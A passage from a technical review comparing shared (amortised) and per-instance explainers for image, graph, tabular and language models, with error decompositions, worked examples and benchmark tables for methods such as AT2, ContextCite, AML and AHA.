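where p_text is the model's answer distribution without the image, p_S its distribution when only S is visible and p_∅ its distribution when nothing is. A positive value means that S moves the answer towards the text-only one. Their bias score, LPB, rises when the question's tokens pull towards the text-only answer and falls when the image pulls away from it.

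Scoring each subset requires a full run of the large vision-language model, so querying fresh subsets throughout training, as FastSHAP does, would take too much compute. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues instead store a batch of subsets and scores for each training example, compute a noisy KernelSHAP estimate from them, and train their explainer, Seq2SHAP, on these estimates. Seq2SHAP takes the large model's internal states at the middle layer as input and handles inputs of any length. Explaining a new input requires two runs of the large model and one of the explainer, which is 187 times faster than KernelSHAP.

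Seq2SHAP justifies its noisy labels with the theory from *Stochastic Amortization*, but that theory covers squared error, and Seq2SHAP mainly uses a cosine loss, which compares only directions. The best prediction under a cosine loss is the average of the labels' directions, which can differ from the direction of the average label. With the labels (0.4, 0.4) and (0.6, 0.2) from the two-patch image, this prediction gives B 0.62 times A's score, while the correct ratio is 0.60. The error is small here but does not disappear with more training data.

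The researchers tested nine models on VLind-Bench-LP, a benchmark for language bias. When they sorted the answers into ten equal groups by LPB, accuracy was 96% in the lowest group and 15% in the highest. Part of this pattern is expected if the benchmark consists of questions like the banana one, where the text-only answer is wrong. The interventions are stronger evidence that LPB is useful. Adding it to the training loss raised accuracy by an average of 4.5 percentage points across eight models, and using it to choose better prompts corrected 30.2% of the wrong answers, compared with 1.9% for a fixed neutral prefix.

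## Accuracy of shared and per-instance explainers compared

Chuang and colleagues say that a shared explainer is faster than a per-instance one but may be less accurate, because it learns what explanations look like in general and does not concentrate on one input. This fits the results on the Adult table, where the shared explainer CoRTX had a larger error than the row-by-row methods. But the shared version of GraphMask found the correct edges far more often than the version fitted to one graph. Shared and per-instance explainers make errors for different reasons, and which error is larger depends on the task.

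### Where the errors come from

Let ℓ(a; x) be the loss of explanation a for input x, and let a\*(x) be the explanation with the lowest loss. The amortisation gap of a shared explainer g with parameters θ is then

$$\mathbb{E}_x\bigl[\ell(g_\theta(x);x)-\ell(a^*(x);x)\bigr]$$

The term "amortisation gap" comes from *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders* (Cremer, Li and Duvenaud, 2018). A variational autoencoder has an encoder that predicts, for each picture, a probability distribution over a few hidden variables. The amortisation gap is what the model loses by using the encoder's prediction instead of fitting the distribution to that picture. Cremer and colleagues separate it from the approximation gap, which remains even after the best fit because the permitted distributions are too simple. Explanations have an approximation gap too. For example, a coarse mask cannot trace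 a thin pole, whether a network predicts the mask or a search finds it, so changing the explainer's scope does not close this gap.

The amortisation gap itself has three parts. Let R(θ) be the expected loss on new inputs and R\* the expected loss of the ideal explanations. Let θ_F be the best parameters the network could have, θ_N the parameters with the lowest loss on the N training inputs, and θ the parameters that training actually reaches. Then

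$$R(\theta)-R^*=\underbrace{R(\theta_F)-R^*}_{\text{capacity}}+\underbrace{R(\theta_N)-R(\theta_F)}_{\text{generalisation}}+\underbrace{R(\theta)-R(\theta_N)}_{\text{training}}$$

The last part can be negative, since stopping training early sometimes improves results on new inputs.

Suppose two equally common inputs have ideal attributions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the loss is the squared distance from the ideal. An explainer that cannot distinguish the inputs has to return the same map for both. Its best choice is (0.5, 0.5), which has an error of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 on each input. This is purely a capacity error, so an explainer that can distinguish the inputs can avoid it. If that explainer stops training halfway, at (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75), it has an error of 0.125 on each input from incomplete training. If it is trained only on the first input, it may return (1, 0) for everything, which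 has an error of 2 on the second input, four times the error of (0.5, 0.5).

A per-instance explainer has no capacity or generalisation error of this kind. Its loss above the ideal is an optimisation error, which depends on how well the search works and how many queries it can make. A search that stops at (0.8, 0.1) on the first input has an error of 0.05. Sharing reduces accuracy only if the amortisation gap is larger than this optimisation error.

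These comparisons measure accuracy by ℓ, but a lower ℓ may not mean a more correct explanation. In the graph-counting test, exact search fully optimized its objective and still missed most of the correct edges because of hindsight bias. So a shared explainer with a higher loss can give a better explanation.

### Measured gaps in encoders

Cremer and colleagues estimated both gaps by fitting a separate distribution to each picture and comparing it with the encoder's prediction. The figures below are in nats, a unit of log-probability, and are for the simplest distributions they tested.

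| Dataset | Approximation gap | Amortisation gap | Amortisation gap, larger encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 1.43 | 1.34 | 1.11 |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 3.06 | 4.22 | 3.09 |
| CIFAR-10, reduced to 3-bit colour | 14.75 | 37.47 | Not tested |

These gaps were measured on training images, so they do not reflect poor generalisation. The amortisation gap grew faster than the approximation gap as the images became harder to model. Larger encoders narrowed the amortisation gap but did not close it, which is consistent with the claim in *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) that too little capacity widens the gap. However, each larger encoder had a newly trained decoder, and the decoder adapts to its encoder. An explained model is frozen, so it cannot adapt to its explainer.

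Besides adding parameters, changing how a shared network summarizes its input can also improve its accuracy. *Three Costs of Amortizing Gaussian Process Inference with Neural Processes* (2026) studies networks that predict a whole function from a set of observed points. The usual design averages the points' representations, which discards information the ideal answer depends on. When the network also averages products of the representations, the gap between its answer and the ideal one shrinks much faster as the number of points grows. By the paper's fitted slopes, ten times as many points reduce the gap about 6-fold with plain averages and about 56-fold with products.

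Sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to break a language model's internal activations into interpretable features, raise the same issue. An encoder predicts how strongly each feature is active, and a decoder rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of feature directions. With the decoder fixed, one can instead search for the best strengths for each activation separately. This is called sparse coding, and Amos treats it as a standard application of amortised optimisation. Suppose three feature directions of equal length lie 120 degrees apart in a plane, so that they sum to zero, and each activation contains one or two of the features at strength 1. Searching for the non-negative strengths with the smallest total that rebuild the activation recovers the right features every time. The usual encoder computes each strength as a weighted sum of the activation plus a constant, and sets negative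 results to zero. To give feature 1 a strength of 1 whenever it is present, alone or with either of the others, the constant must be 1 and the weighted sum for feature 1's own direction must be zero. But the encoder then also gives feature 1 a strength of 1 when only features 2 and 3 are present. More training data cannot remove this error, because it comes from the encoder's limited capacity.

### An information bottleneck for images

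Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, built the same explanation method at both scopes. They add noise inside an image classifier and look for the places where it does the least harm. At a chosen layer, they replace the feature map R with

$$Z=\lambda R+(1-\lambda)\epsilon$$

where ε is random noise with the same mean and variance as R. Each value of λ lies between 0 and 1, and 0 means that nothing but noise gets through. The loss is the classification loss plus β times the amount of information that passes. For a feature whose value is r standard deviations from its mean, their definition makes this amount

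$$-\ln(1-\lambda)+\tfrac12\bigl((1-\lambda)^2+\lambda^2r^2-1\bigr)$$

The information is zero at λ = 0 and 0.82 nats, or about 1.2 bits, at λ = 0.5 and r = 2. The heatmap sums this information over all channels at each position. The classifier does not need a region that scores zero, although it may still use that region when there is no noise.

The per-instance version, the Per-Sample Bottleneck, starts with λ close to 1 everywhere and takes ten gradient steps on one picture, using ten noisy copies at each step. The shared version, the Readout Bottleneck, trains a three-layer network on the ImageNet training set to predict λ by combining feature maps from several depths of the classifier.

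Schulz and colleagues compared shared and per-instance explainers on ImageNet pictures using two scores. The degradation score is the area between two curves, one for removing the least important tiles first and one for removing the most important first. The box score is the share of the n highest-scoring pixels that fall inside an annotator's box, where n is the number of pixels in the box. Higher is better on both.

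| Test | Random | Grad-CAM | Readout (shared) | Per-Sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degradation, ResNet-50 | 0.000 | 0.536 | 0.536 | 0.572 |
| Degradation, VGG-16 | 0.000 | 0.510 | 0.490 | 0.582 |
| Box, ResNet-50 | 0.167 | 0.465 | 0.484 | 0.620 |
| Box, VGG-16 | 0.167 | 0.399 | 0.437 | 0.593 |

The per-instance version scored better in every comparison, and Schulz and colleagues generally recommend it. They used the degradation score to choose settings for both versions, so the box score is the more independent test, although it measures localisation.

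I would not put the whole difference down to scope, however.

The Per-Sample Bottleneck and the shared Readout Bottleneck are placed at different layers, with the shared one earlier in the network. The per-instance fit is also given the correct class and can remove evidence against it, whereas the shared network predicts λ without being given the class. At the setting in the table, similar amounts of information got through, but the noise raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.0% to 98.4% with the Per-Sample Bottleneck and lowered it to 66.0% with the Readout Bottleneck. Part of the gap may therefore come from access to the correct class. When the classifier gets an image wrong, the per-instance fit shows what would support the correct class, so it does not explain the mistake.

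Schulz and colleagues say that the per-instance version may discard some of the evidence when a picture contains several objects of the same class, and that its maps vary slightly from run to run.

### Edge masks for graphs

GNNExplainer fits one mask value to each edge of a single graph, so that the kept edges preserve the explained model's prediction. PGExplainer has much the same aim but uses a shared network to predict each edge's value from the embeddings of the edge's two nodes. Two edges whose nodes have identical embeddings must therefore get the same score. In a molecule with two identical chemical groups, GNNExplainer can keep one group and drop the other, while PGExplainer has to treat them alike, which may be the better explanation if the model used both.

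The original PGExplainer paper reports an improvement of up to 24.7% over the leading earlier method for explaining graph classification, measured by the area under the ROC curve (the probability that a correct edge scores higher than an incorrect one). Other groups' results are less favourable. PGExplainer did worse than a plain gradient method in one of Wang and colleagues' tests, and on one of Xie and colleagues' datasets it did no worse when trained for the wrong task than when trained for the right one. These results suggest that PGExplainer's training can fail, although both groups were proposing rival methods and neither result is a direct comparison with GNNExplainer.

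GraphMask gives clearer evidence about the effect of scope because Schlichtkrull and colleagues tested the same method with shared and per-instance explainers. Sharing greatly improved accuracy in the counting test. That test had a known answer and an objective prone to hindsight bias, so the result shows how much sharing can help under those conditions but is weak evidence of how much it helps on a typical graph.

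### Attributing a language model's answer to its context

Language models often answer questions from a text supplied with the question, called the context. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, find out which sentences of the context led to an answer by fitting a small model to each answer:

1. Remove each sentence with probability one half, and repeat this to get, say, 32 shortened contexts.
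2. For each shortened context, compute the probability p that the language model would give its original answer.
3. Convert p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which have no upper or lower limit and so suit a linear model better.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds from which sentences are present, with a penalty that sets most of the weights to zero.

The remaining weights are the attributions. The penalty works because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 shortened contexts were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

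AT2, from Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, replaces the separate fits with one shared set of weights. A language model has many attention heads, each of which assigns weights to earlier words as the model writes. AT2 scores sentence i as

$$s_i=\sum_h\theta_h A_h(i)$$

where A_h(i) is the attention that head h gives to the sentence while the model writes the answer. The coefficients θ are the same for all contexts, and AT2 learns them by predicting the effects of random removals, much as ContextCite does. Training used 2,000 examples with 32 removals each, or about 64,000 runs of the language model. Explaining a new answer then takes less than half the time of a single run.

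The researchers evaluated shared and per-instance explainers with two measures. The first is the fall in the answer's log-probability after removing the five highest-scoring sentences or words. The second, the linear datamodeling score (LDS), is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects of random removals. On question answering and news summaries, AT2 performed about as well as surrogates fitted separately to each answer using many removals. Averaging the attention heads without learned coefficients did much worse for one of the two models, Phi-3.5-mini.

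The per-answer surrogates are a strong baseline. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026), ContextCite reached an LDS between 0.77 and 0.94 across three language models and two datasets. The shared explainer matches such a method with one coefficient per head. This suggests that the amortisation gap is small, at least for the effects of removal, which both methods learn to predict.

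AT2 is still limited by its reliance on attention, which shows which words the model draws on directly but not how those words got their meaning from others. Suppose one sentence names a scientist and the next says "she won the prize". When the model names the winner, it may attend mostly to the second sentence, because its internal representation of "she" already includes the name. Removing the first sentence would change the answer, which ContextCite can detect but AT2 may miss. Attention also reflects all the candidates for the next word, including those the model did not write. If the model gave "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, it probably attended to evidence for both.

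### When a shared explainer beats its own training labels

*Jevidence* (Cheng, Geuter and colleagues, 2026) reports a test by a different group. It explains language models that work as classifiers, choosing among fixed answers without writing text. The explainer, also called Jevidence, resembles AT2 but includes attention from several positions just before the answer. It learns from leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the chosen answer's probability falls when one passage is removed.

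Cheng and colleagues used 3,279 questions from seven datasets to check how often each method's top-ranked passage was one that people had marked as evidence. Jevidence beat leave-one-out on 20 of 24 models, even though its training labels came from leave-one-out. It also beat AT2 and ContextCite with 128 removals on the models built from Google's Gemma family, where ContextCite took 68 to 88 times as long.

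Leave-one-out directly measures the effect of removing one passage, so Jevidence cannot be more accurate about that effect. The two methods roughly tied on questions where a single passage can change the prediction. Jevidence's advantage came from other cases, such as texts that repeated the evidence. Leave-one-out gives neither copy any credit, because the other copy is still there when one is removed. A method that marks both copies may describe the model better.

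Jevidence also did better on questions that the model answers without relying on the context. For these questions, the marked passage is relevant but did not drive the answer, so pointing to it misdescribes the model. Cheng and colleagues accept this because they want evidence relevant to the question, whatever the model answered. In another of their tests, the model judges whether a proposed figure from a financial report is correct. Replacing the correct figure with a wrong one or with the letter x barely affected how often Jevidence found the marked evidence, but it sharply reduced leave-one-out's success rate. This consistency is useful for finding references but could be a fault when explaining the model, since the model may use different passages to reject a figure than to accept one.

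### Inputs unlike the explainer's training data

A shared explainer may fail on inputs unlike its training data, but AT2 performed well on the shifts it was tested on. Its coefficients worked about as well when learned from a general set of instructions as when learned from the task itself. It also worked on whole sentences after training only on single tokens. Jevidence was trained on documents of about 8 passages and still outperformed the other methods on test documents of about 37.

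AT2 and Jevidence have an advantage over many other explainers because they take the explained model's own attention on the new input and have few parameters (256 to 768 for the eight main models in Cheng and colleagues' experiments). If the model handles an unusual text differently, its attention will often change too. Dabkowski and Gal's masking network for AlexNet lacks this information because it never runs AlexNet on the new picture, so the good results for AT2 and Jevidence do not carry over to it. Training on a wide range of classes probably helps image maskers, as Phang and colleagues' experiments with few images per class suggest.

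A change of model can cause trouble even when the explainer is trained again. Cheng and colleagues first trained AT2 on all the attention heads of four Gemma-based models, as its original design prescribes. Many of those heads can attend only to the last 1,024 tokens. Using only the heads that can attend to the whole text improved the results considerably:

| Explained model | All heads (%) | Whole-text heads only (%) |
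|---|---|---|
| Jeff-1.1-Large | 38.2 | 54.9 |
| Jeff-1.1-Medium | 43.3 | 64.4 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 27.7 | 41.5 |
| Gemma-4-12B-it | 34.8 | 57.1 |

The figures show how often the top passage was one that people had marked. The version with all heads could have set the extra coefficients to zero, so lack of capacity cannot explain its lower score. Either training or generalisation went wrong, or the extra heads helped to predict removal effects but not to find the marked evidence.

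Some explanations transfer between inputs because the features mean the same thing for every input. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya et al., 2026) scores a language model's internal components, such as its attention heads, and learns one fixed ranking per task. A given attention head may do the same job in every sentence, whereas a fixed ranking of pixels would be useless because objects appear in different places in each picture. The learned rankings also transferred to related tasks.

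A per-instance explainer adapts to unusual inputs more directly than a shared one because it queries the explained model on each input. The model's odd responses to altered inputs can still make its explanations inaccurate. A user of a shared explainer can get some of the same protection by removing the marked features and querying the model again, which would reveal a mask that missed the evidence.

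### When sharing helps and when it hurts

Sharing can reduce noise. Suppose a per-instance method samples a few removals and returns an unbiased estimate with an expected squared error of N. A shared explainer that cannot tell m inputs apart in effect averages their estimates. If the ideal explanations lie at an average squared distance V from their mean, its expected error is

$$V+\frac{N}{m}$$

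Sharing helps if this is less than N. With the ideal attributions (1, 0) and (0, 1), V is 0.5 and m is 2, so sharing helps only if N is above 1. With (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) instead, V is 0.02, so sharing helps whenever N is above 0.04. The same two quantities matter for a real network, although it does not average inputs in such neat groups. Sharing works best when each estimate is noisy and similar inputs have similar explanations.

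An experiment with AT2 fits this account. Each HotpotQA question comes with several passages, only two of which are needed to answer it. The researchers kept the passages that each method ranked highest and had the language model answer again. Answers improved more with AT2's ranking than with that of surrogates fitted to each question from 32 removals. Noise from using so few removals is a likely reason. More removals reduce this noise, so a user who can run enough of them no longer has this reason to use a shared explainer.

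Sharing an explainer across instances can also help when several explanations achieve a low loss and a per-instance search finds a misleading one, as in the GraphMask test. The benefit depends on the shared network's inputs. With enough information, the network could learn the same misleading solution, or encode the label in its explanations if the evaluator is trained with it.

Sharing an explainer reduces accuracy most on inputs with unusual explanations, and average scores can hide this. Suppose a shared explainer has an error of 0.01 on 99% of inputs and 2 on the remaining 1%, whose explanations are unusual. Its average error is about 0.03, lower than that of a per-instance method with an error of 0.05 on every input. But its error on the unusual inputs is 40 times that of the per-instance method, and a user investigating a strange prediction is likely to be looking at one of these inputs.

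## Refining a shared explainer on the input at hand

A user who doubts a shared explainer's map for an unusual input can refine it with a few gradient steps or extra queries on that input, instead of starting a per-instance fit from scratch. Amos calls such designs semi-amortised. They are meant to close the amortisation gap on a particular input with less computation than a full search.

### Pretraining on many images, fine-tuning on one

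Barkan, Asher and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Explain*, built an image explainer called LTX this way. (The paper shares its title with the one on L2X, but the methods are different.) To explain a vision transformer, LTX starts from a copy of it and replaces the classification layer with a small network that gives each of the 196 patches a score between 0 and 1. Interpolation enlarges these scores to a full-size mask m, and the frozen classifier receives

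$$x^m=x\odot m+z(1-m)$$

where z is a single learned number that fills the hidden area. The loss is the cross-entropy between the classifier's output for this image and the class to explain, plus 30 times a penalty on mask values above zero. The paper also describes a term for the removed part of the image, but the experiments leave it out, so LTX plays only the preservation game.

LTX pretrains its explainer on 1,000 ImageNet images, one per class, and uses another 1,000 for validation. So few images are enough partly because the explainer starts as a copy of a trained network. For each new image, LTX continues gradient descent on the same loss with that image alone, for at most 25 steps. It keeps the version of the explainer that scores best on the chosen evaluation metric for that image, and uses the pretrained map if no step improves the score.

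LTX's explainer takes an image but no class as input, so after pretraining it produces only one map for a photograph of a dog on a sofa. To explain "sofa", the user fine-tunes the explainer with that class in the loss. Explaining "dog" requires a second run. Anything class-specific in LTX's maps therefore comes from the 25 fine-tuning steps.

The table compares LTX with the best other method on each measure, for the class the model predicted. The first two rows show how long that class stays the model's top prediction as pixels are blacked out, while insertion and deletion track its probability.

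| Measure (%) | ViT-B, LTX | ViT-B, best other | ResNet-101, LTX | ResNet-101, best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least important pixels removed first (higher is better) | 64.83 | 54.61 | 61.13 | 55.78 |
| Most important pixels removed first (lower is better) | 11.19 | 17.03 | 8.65 | 12.31 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 54.40 | 48.96 | 50.52 | 51.50 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 11.07 | 14.20 | 9.24 | 12.15 |

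LTX used the first two measures to choose among its fine-tuning steps. On the vision transformer, its lead on insertion and deletion is about half its lead on the matching measures in the first two rows, and on ResNet-101 it falls slightly behind on insertion. The ResNet maps are only 7 by 7 before enlargement, which may also weaken the ResNet results.

No table scores the pretrained stage alone, so it is unclear how much the shared explainer contributes. In the one example the paper gives, blacking out 20% of the pixels in the pretrained map's order changed the prediction. After LTX had taken four fine-tuning steps, blacking out 10% was enough.

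### AML: the same two stages for text

Barkan, Toib and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Explainability via Attributive Masking Learning*, applied the design to language models and scored both stages. Their explainer, AML, is a language model with a small network on top that gives each token i a value a_i between 0 and 1. AML also receives the prediction it has to explain. It learns a vector z_j for every class j and a general vector z₀, and it appends

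$$z_0+\sum_j F_j(x)\,z_j$$

to the text, where F_j(x) is the explained model's probability for class j. If the model calls a review 90% positive, the appended vector is z₀ plus 0.9 times the "positive" vector and 0.1 times the "negative" one. The experiments always supply the model's own prediction, so they do not test explanations of other classes.

To mask a token, AML blends its vector with that of the mask token, in the proportion a_i to 1 − a_i. This gives a kept text x′. Swapping the proportions gives the removed text x″. The loss is

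$$\mathcal{L}=-\lambda_p\sum_j F_j(x)\log F_j(x')-\lambda_{inv}\log\bigl(1-F_y(x'')\bigr)-\frac{\lambda_a}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log(1-a_i)$$

where y is the predicted class and k the number of tokens. The first term asks the kept text to reproduce the original prediction. The second asks the removed text to lose it: before weighting, this term is 2.30 if the removed text still gets a probability of 0.9 for class y, and 0.11 if the probability falls to 0.1. The third keeps the scores low. On its own it does not favour sharp maps, since it charges 1.20 for scores of 0.9 and 0.1 but only 0.69 for two scores of 0.5. Any sharpness has to come from the other two terms.

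AML tunes the three weights on validation data, separately for each dataset and evaluation metric. Its sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores therefore come from separately tuned explainers, and one map may not achieve both. The two main terms also matter less than the loss suggests. With DistilBERT on a dataset of emotional messages, the full pretrained explainer had a comprehensiveness of 0.57, and a version without the first term had 0.59.

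About 1,000 texts were enough for pretraining. Fine-tuning then continues on a single text with the class vectors frozen. Each step needs a forward and a backward pass through both the explainer and the explained model, and one last forward pass produces the map. Assuming every pass takes the same amount of compute, n steps require 4n + 1 passes, or 41 for ten steps. This count excludes the queries used to compute the evaluation metric during fine-tuning. The explainer can be much smaller than the explained model. RoBERTa served as the explainer for Llama 2 and Mistral, which have seven billion parameters each.

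The next table shows comprehensiveness with RoBERTa as the explained model. Among the competing methods, DecompX tracks each token's contribution through the layers, and Sequential Integrated Gradients applies integrated gradients to one word at a time.

| Dataset | AML, pretrained only | AML, fine-tuned | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (film-review sentences) | 0.235 | 0.576 | 0.393 (DecompX) |
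| Rotten Tomatoes (film reviews) | 0.271 | 0.516 | 0.324 (Sequential Integrated Gradients) |
| IMDB (long film reviews) | 0.518 | 0.787 | 0.544 (DecompX) |
| EMR (emotional messages) | 0.595 | 0.738 | 0.647 (LIME) |

On all four datasets, an existing method outperforms the pretrained explainer, but the fine-tuned explainer performs best. On SST2, fine-tuning AML raised its time per text from 0.01 to 1.5 seconds, while DecompX took 0.14 seconds. Text length had little effect on AML's time. It took 1.6 seconds on IMDB reviews, which averaged 226 words, compared with about 1.4 minutes for Sequential Integrated Gradients.

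### Fitting to the evaluation metric

The increase from 0.235 to 0.576 probably overstates the benefit of fine-tuning. During fine-tuning, AML monitors the evaluation metric on the text being explained and returns the map that scores best. Barkan and colleagues then report the same metric on the same text. Selecting the best map this way would raise the score even if the steps changed the map at random. If 25 candidate maps had independent, normally distributed scores, the best would on average score about two standard deviations above the mean. Successive fine-tuning steps produce similar maps, so the real effect is smaller, and the gradient steps presumably account for much of the increase. But the pretrained explainer produces only one map per text, so its score doesn't benefit from this selection.

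Choosing a map this way is fair, because the metric requires only queries to the model and no labels, so any user could do the same. Removing AML's top words does lower the probability by the amount reported, but the score is no longer independent evidence that the map is faithful in other respects. A beam search from *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, which directly optimises the metric, beat fine-tuned AML on SST2 when BERT was the explained model (0.517 against 0.467). With RoBERTa the same search scored only 0.137, which is so low for a method that optimises the metric that something may have gone wrong with that baseline.

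Barkan and colleagues tested AML against a target it could not tune for, the passages that people had marked in the Movie Reviews data from the ERASER benchmark. They compared these passages with each method's top 25 tokens. Fine-tuning raised AML's macro F1 only from 0.110 to 0.118, while DecompX scored 0.102. For this test they had tuned AML to comprehensiveness averaged over several cut-offs. Fine-tuning roughly doubled that measure for BERT on SST2, from 0.140 to 0.286.

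The comprehensiveness figures need independent support, which the second test does not provide. But the contrast does not prove that the gain is meaningless, because the second test uses a BERT model instead of RoBERTa, on a different dataset, and measures agreement with people rather than faithfulness. A map could become much more faithful without moving any closer to the human markings.

With RoBERTa, fine-tuned AML's sufficiency scores are slightly negative on Rotten Tomatoes (−0.013) and IMDB (−0.017), which is another reason for caution. In Hase and colleagues' random searches on SNLI, negative scores were a sign that the search had exploited the model's responses to unfamiliar inputs.

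Fine-tuning may also bring back hindsight bias. In the counting task, a shared explainer that treats all 8s alike keeps both 8s in the row 8, 3, 8, 1. Gradient steps on that row alone can make it drop one of them, because keeping a single 8 satisfies the losses of both LTX and AML with a lower size penalty. A short run from a good starting point may stop before that happens, but neither paper tests this.

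### Fine-tuning on a ranking

A more recent method makes the evaluation metric itself the training loss. Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, train an image explainer called AHA directly on the deletion and insertion curves. These depend on the order of the pixels, and sorting has no useful gradient, so AHA replaces it with a soft version. During training it averages the map over a grid of regions and compares each region's score a_i with evenly spaced target values p_j, one for each rank:

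$$P=\mathrm{Sinkhorn}\Bigl(-\frac{(a_i-p_j)^2}{\tau}\Bigr)$$

The Sinkhorn procedure exponentiates these numbers, then alternately rescales rows and columns until each sums to one. P then gives each region's share of each rank. For example, if patches A and B have scores of 0.9 and 0.4 and the target values are 1 and 0.5, the top rank is 92% A and 8% B at a temperature τ of 0.1, and 56% A and 44% B at τ = 1. Raising A's score shifts these shares smoothly, which gives the explainer a usable gradient. AHA also adds random noise during training to try different orders.

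Unlike LTX, AHA receives the class as a learned vector, so its maps can be class-specific before any refinement. The optional refinement takes a few gradient steps on one image with the same loss but without the noise. Schinagl and colleagues fix the number of steps in advance and score the explainer with and without refinement. The table gives results for a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. TIS removes subsets of patches and measures how the prediction changes, and MDA searches for the best order of patches in each image. "Average drop" is the percentage fall in the class score after multiplying the image by the map.

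| Method | Insertion minus deletion (higher is better) | Average drop (lower is better) | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| AHA, shared explainer only | 0.473 | 15.9 | 0.016 |
| AHA, three steps | 0.527 | 12.5 | 0.547 |
| TIS | 0.496 | 11.2 | 1.167 |
| MDA | 0.456 | 48.7 | 13.645 |

Refinement brings a much smaller gain here than in AML, probably because the shared stage has already trained on the metric. The results in the first column are still subject to the problem of fitting to the metric. Average drop also improved even though it is not part of the loss, which suggests that the refined maps are better more generally. TIS still does better on average drop.

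MAS is a stricter variant of insertion and deletion that also takes the size of the scores into account. Schinagl and colleagues report MAS after refinement only for explainers moved from one vision transformer to another. When they applied the ViT-B/32 explainer to ViT-B/16, three refinement steps raised insertion minus deletion from 0.650 to 0.739, above the 0.715 of the unrefined explainer trained for ViT-B/16. But MAS rose only from 0.417 to 0.427, still below the ViT-B/16 explainer's 0.471. In the opposite direction, MAS rose from 0.544 to 0.590, matching the ViT-B/32 explainer's 0.589. Refinement can therefore greatly improve the metric it optimizes while barely improving a closely related one, though this does not always happen.

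A planted shortcut gives the most direct evidence that refinement can correct a shared explainer. Schinagl and colleagues retrained ViT-B/16 with a small white circle in every training picture of sunglasses, and its accuracy on sunglasses with the circle rose to 100%. The AHA explainer had been trained on the original model, without the circle. Its first map marked the usual features of the class, so a user who relied on it would have missed the shortcut. Over five refinement steps using gradients from the retrained model, the map moved towards the circle. The paper shows this in example pictures and gives no success rate.

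### Spending more only on doubtful inputs

LTX, AML and AHA refine every input for which the user asks for it. Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon (2024), in *Selective Explanations*, instead estimate which inputs the shared explainer gets wrong and spend extra queries only on those. Their shared explainer predicts Shapley values and learns from noisy estimates. They offer two ways to estimate its error on a new input x. "Deep uncertainty" trains k explainers that differ only in their random seed and averages the variance of their answers over the d features:

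$$s(x)=\frac{1}{dk}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\mathrm{Var}\bigl(g^1(x)_i,\dots,g^k(x)_i\bigr)$$

where g¹ to gᵏ are the explainers. The experiments use 20 of them. "Learned uncertainty" trains one small network to predict the squared distance between the shared explanation and a sampled one. The first method can miss an error that all 20 explainers share, while the second can learn to expect it.

The user decides what fraction α of inputs should keep the cheap explanation. The threshold is the value of s that a fraction α of a separate calibration set does not exceed. Inputs above the threshold receive a mixture:

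$$\lambda\,g(x)+(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{MC}(x)$$

MC(x) is a Monte Carlo estimate, computed for this input from a sample of feature subsets or orders. Mixing it with the shared explainer's output helps because their errors tend to differ. Suppose the shared explainer has an expected squared error of 0.08, the Monte Carlo estimate has 0.02, and the errors are uncorrelated. The best weight λ on the shared explainer is then 0.02 / (0.08 + 0.02) = 0.2, and the mixture has an error of 0.016, lower than that of either explanation alone. Monteiro Paes and colleagues group the calibration inputs by uncertainty and compute a weight for each group. Exact Shapley values would take too much computation, so they use a second Monte Carlo estimate instead.

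The experiments used two tabular and two text datasets, with 4,000 examples each. The table gives the shared explainer's mean squared error on all test inputs and on the half with the lowest estimated uncertainty.

| Dataset | All inputs | Most trusted half |
|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 0.014 | 0.003 |
| News (article sharing) | 0.032 | 0.025 |
| Yelp (reviews) | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Toxigen (toxic text) | 0.032 | 0.007 |

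The estimates separated good explanations from bad ones very well on Adult and Toxigen but only moderately well on News. On the two text datasets, learned uncertainty performed almost as well as an oracle that knew the true errors.

Refinement clearly improved the worst explanations. When Monteiro Paes and colleagues refined the explanations for 20% of the Yelp reviews, the rank correlation with the reference Shapley values was higher for the worst 4% of explanations than for the worst 10% without refinement. The average correlation rose from 0.2 to above 0.3, which is still low, so many of the explanations remained poor. On News and Toxigen, the Monte Carlo estimates were worse than the shared explanations. Substituting them for the doubtful explanations raised the error, but mixing the two lowered it.

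These gains do not have AML's problem, because the method never uses the reference, a KernelSHAP run with more than 8,000 queries per text, to choose or mix an explanation. However, squared error and rank correlation do not always agree, so an estimate meant to detect large squared errors can miss an explanation whose ranking is badly wrong.

A refined explanation costs n + 1 model calls instead of one, where n is the number of queries behind the Monte Carlo estimate. Sampling 12 feature orders for a text of 100 tokens takes 12 × 100 + 1 = 1,201 queries. If 20% of texts get this treatment, the average is about 241 calls per text. A user can also start from a budget N for the average number of calls and set

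$$\alpha=\frac{n+1-N}{n}$$

For a budget of 100 calls, α is 0.918, so about 8% of the texts get a refined explanation. Learned uncertainty is more practical than deep uncertainty, which requires training and running 20 explainers. On Toxigen, selective explanations with about 1,000 queries had a lower error than a plain Monte Carlo estimate with about 6,000.

### The explained model's own uncertainty

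The explained model's uncertainty about its prediction is another signal, and it is available before any explainer has run. Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026) use it in *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. They measure it as the variance between trees for a random forest, and as the variance over 50 runs with dropout, which switches off random units in each run, for a neural network. They propose either sending uncertain inputs to an explanation method that needs more computation or declining to explain them. Their experiments on computational savings test only the second option.

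If uncertainty takes m model calls, an explanation takes d, and the user declines a fraction ν of inputs, the cost relative to explaining everything is

$$q=\frac{m}{d}+(1-\nu)$$

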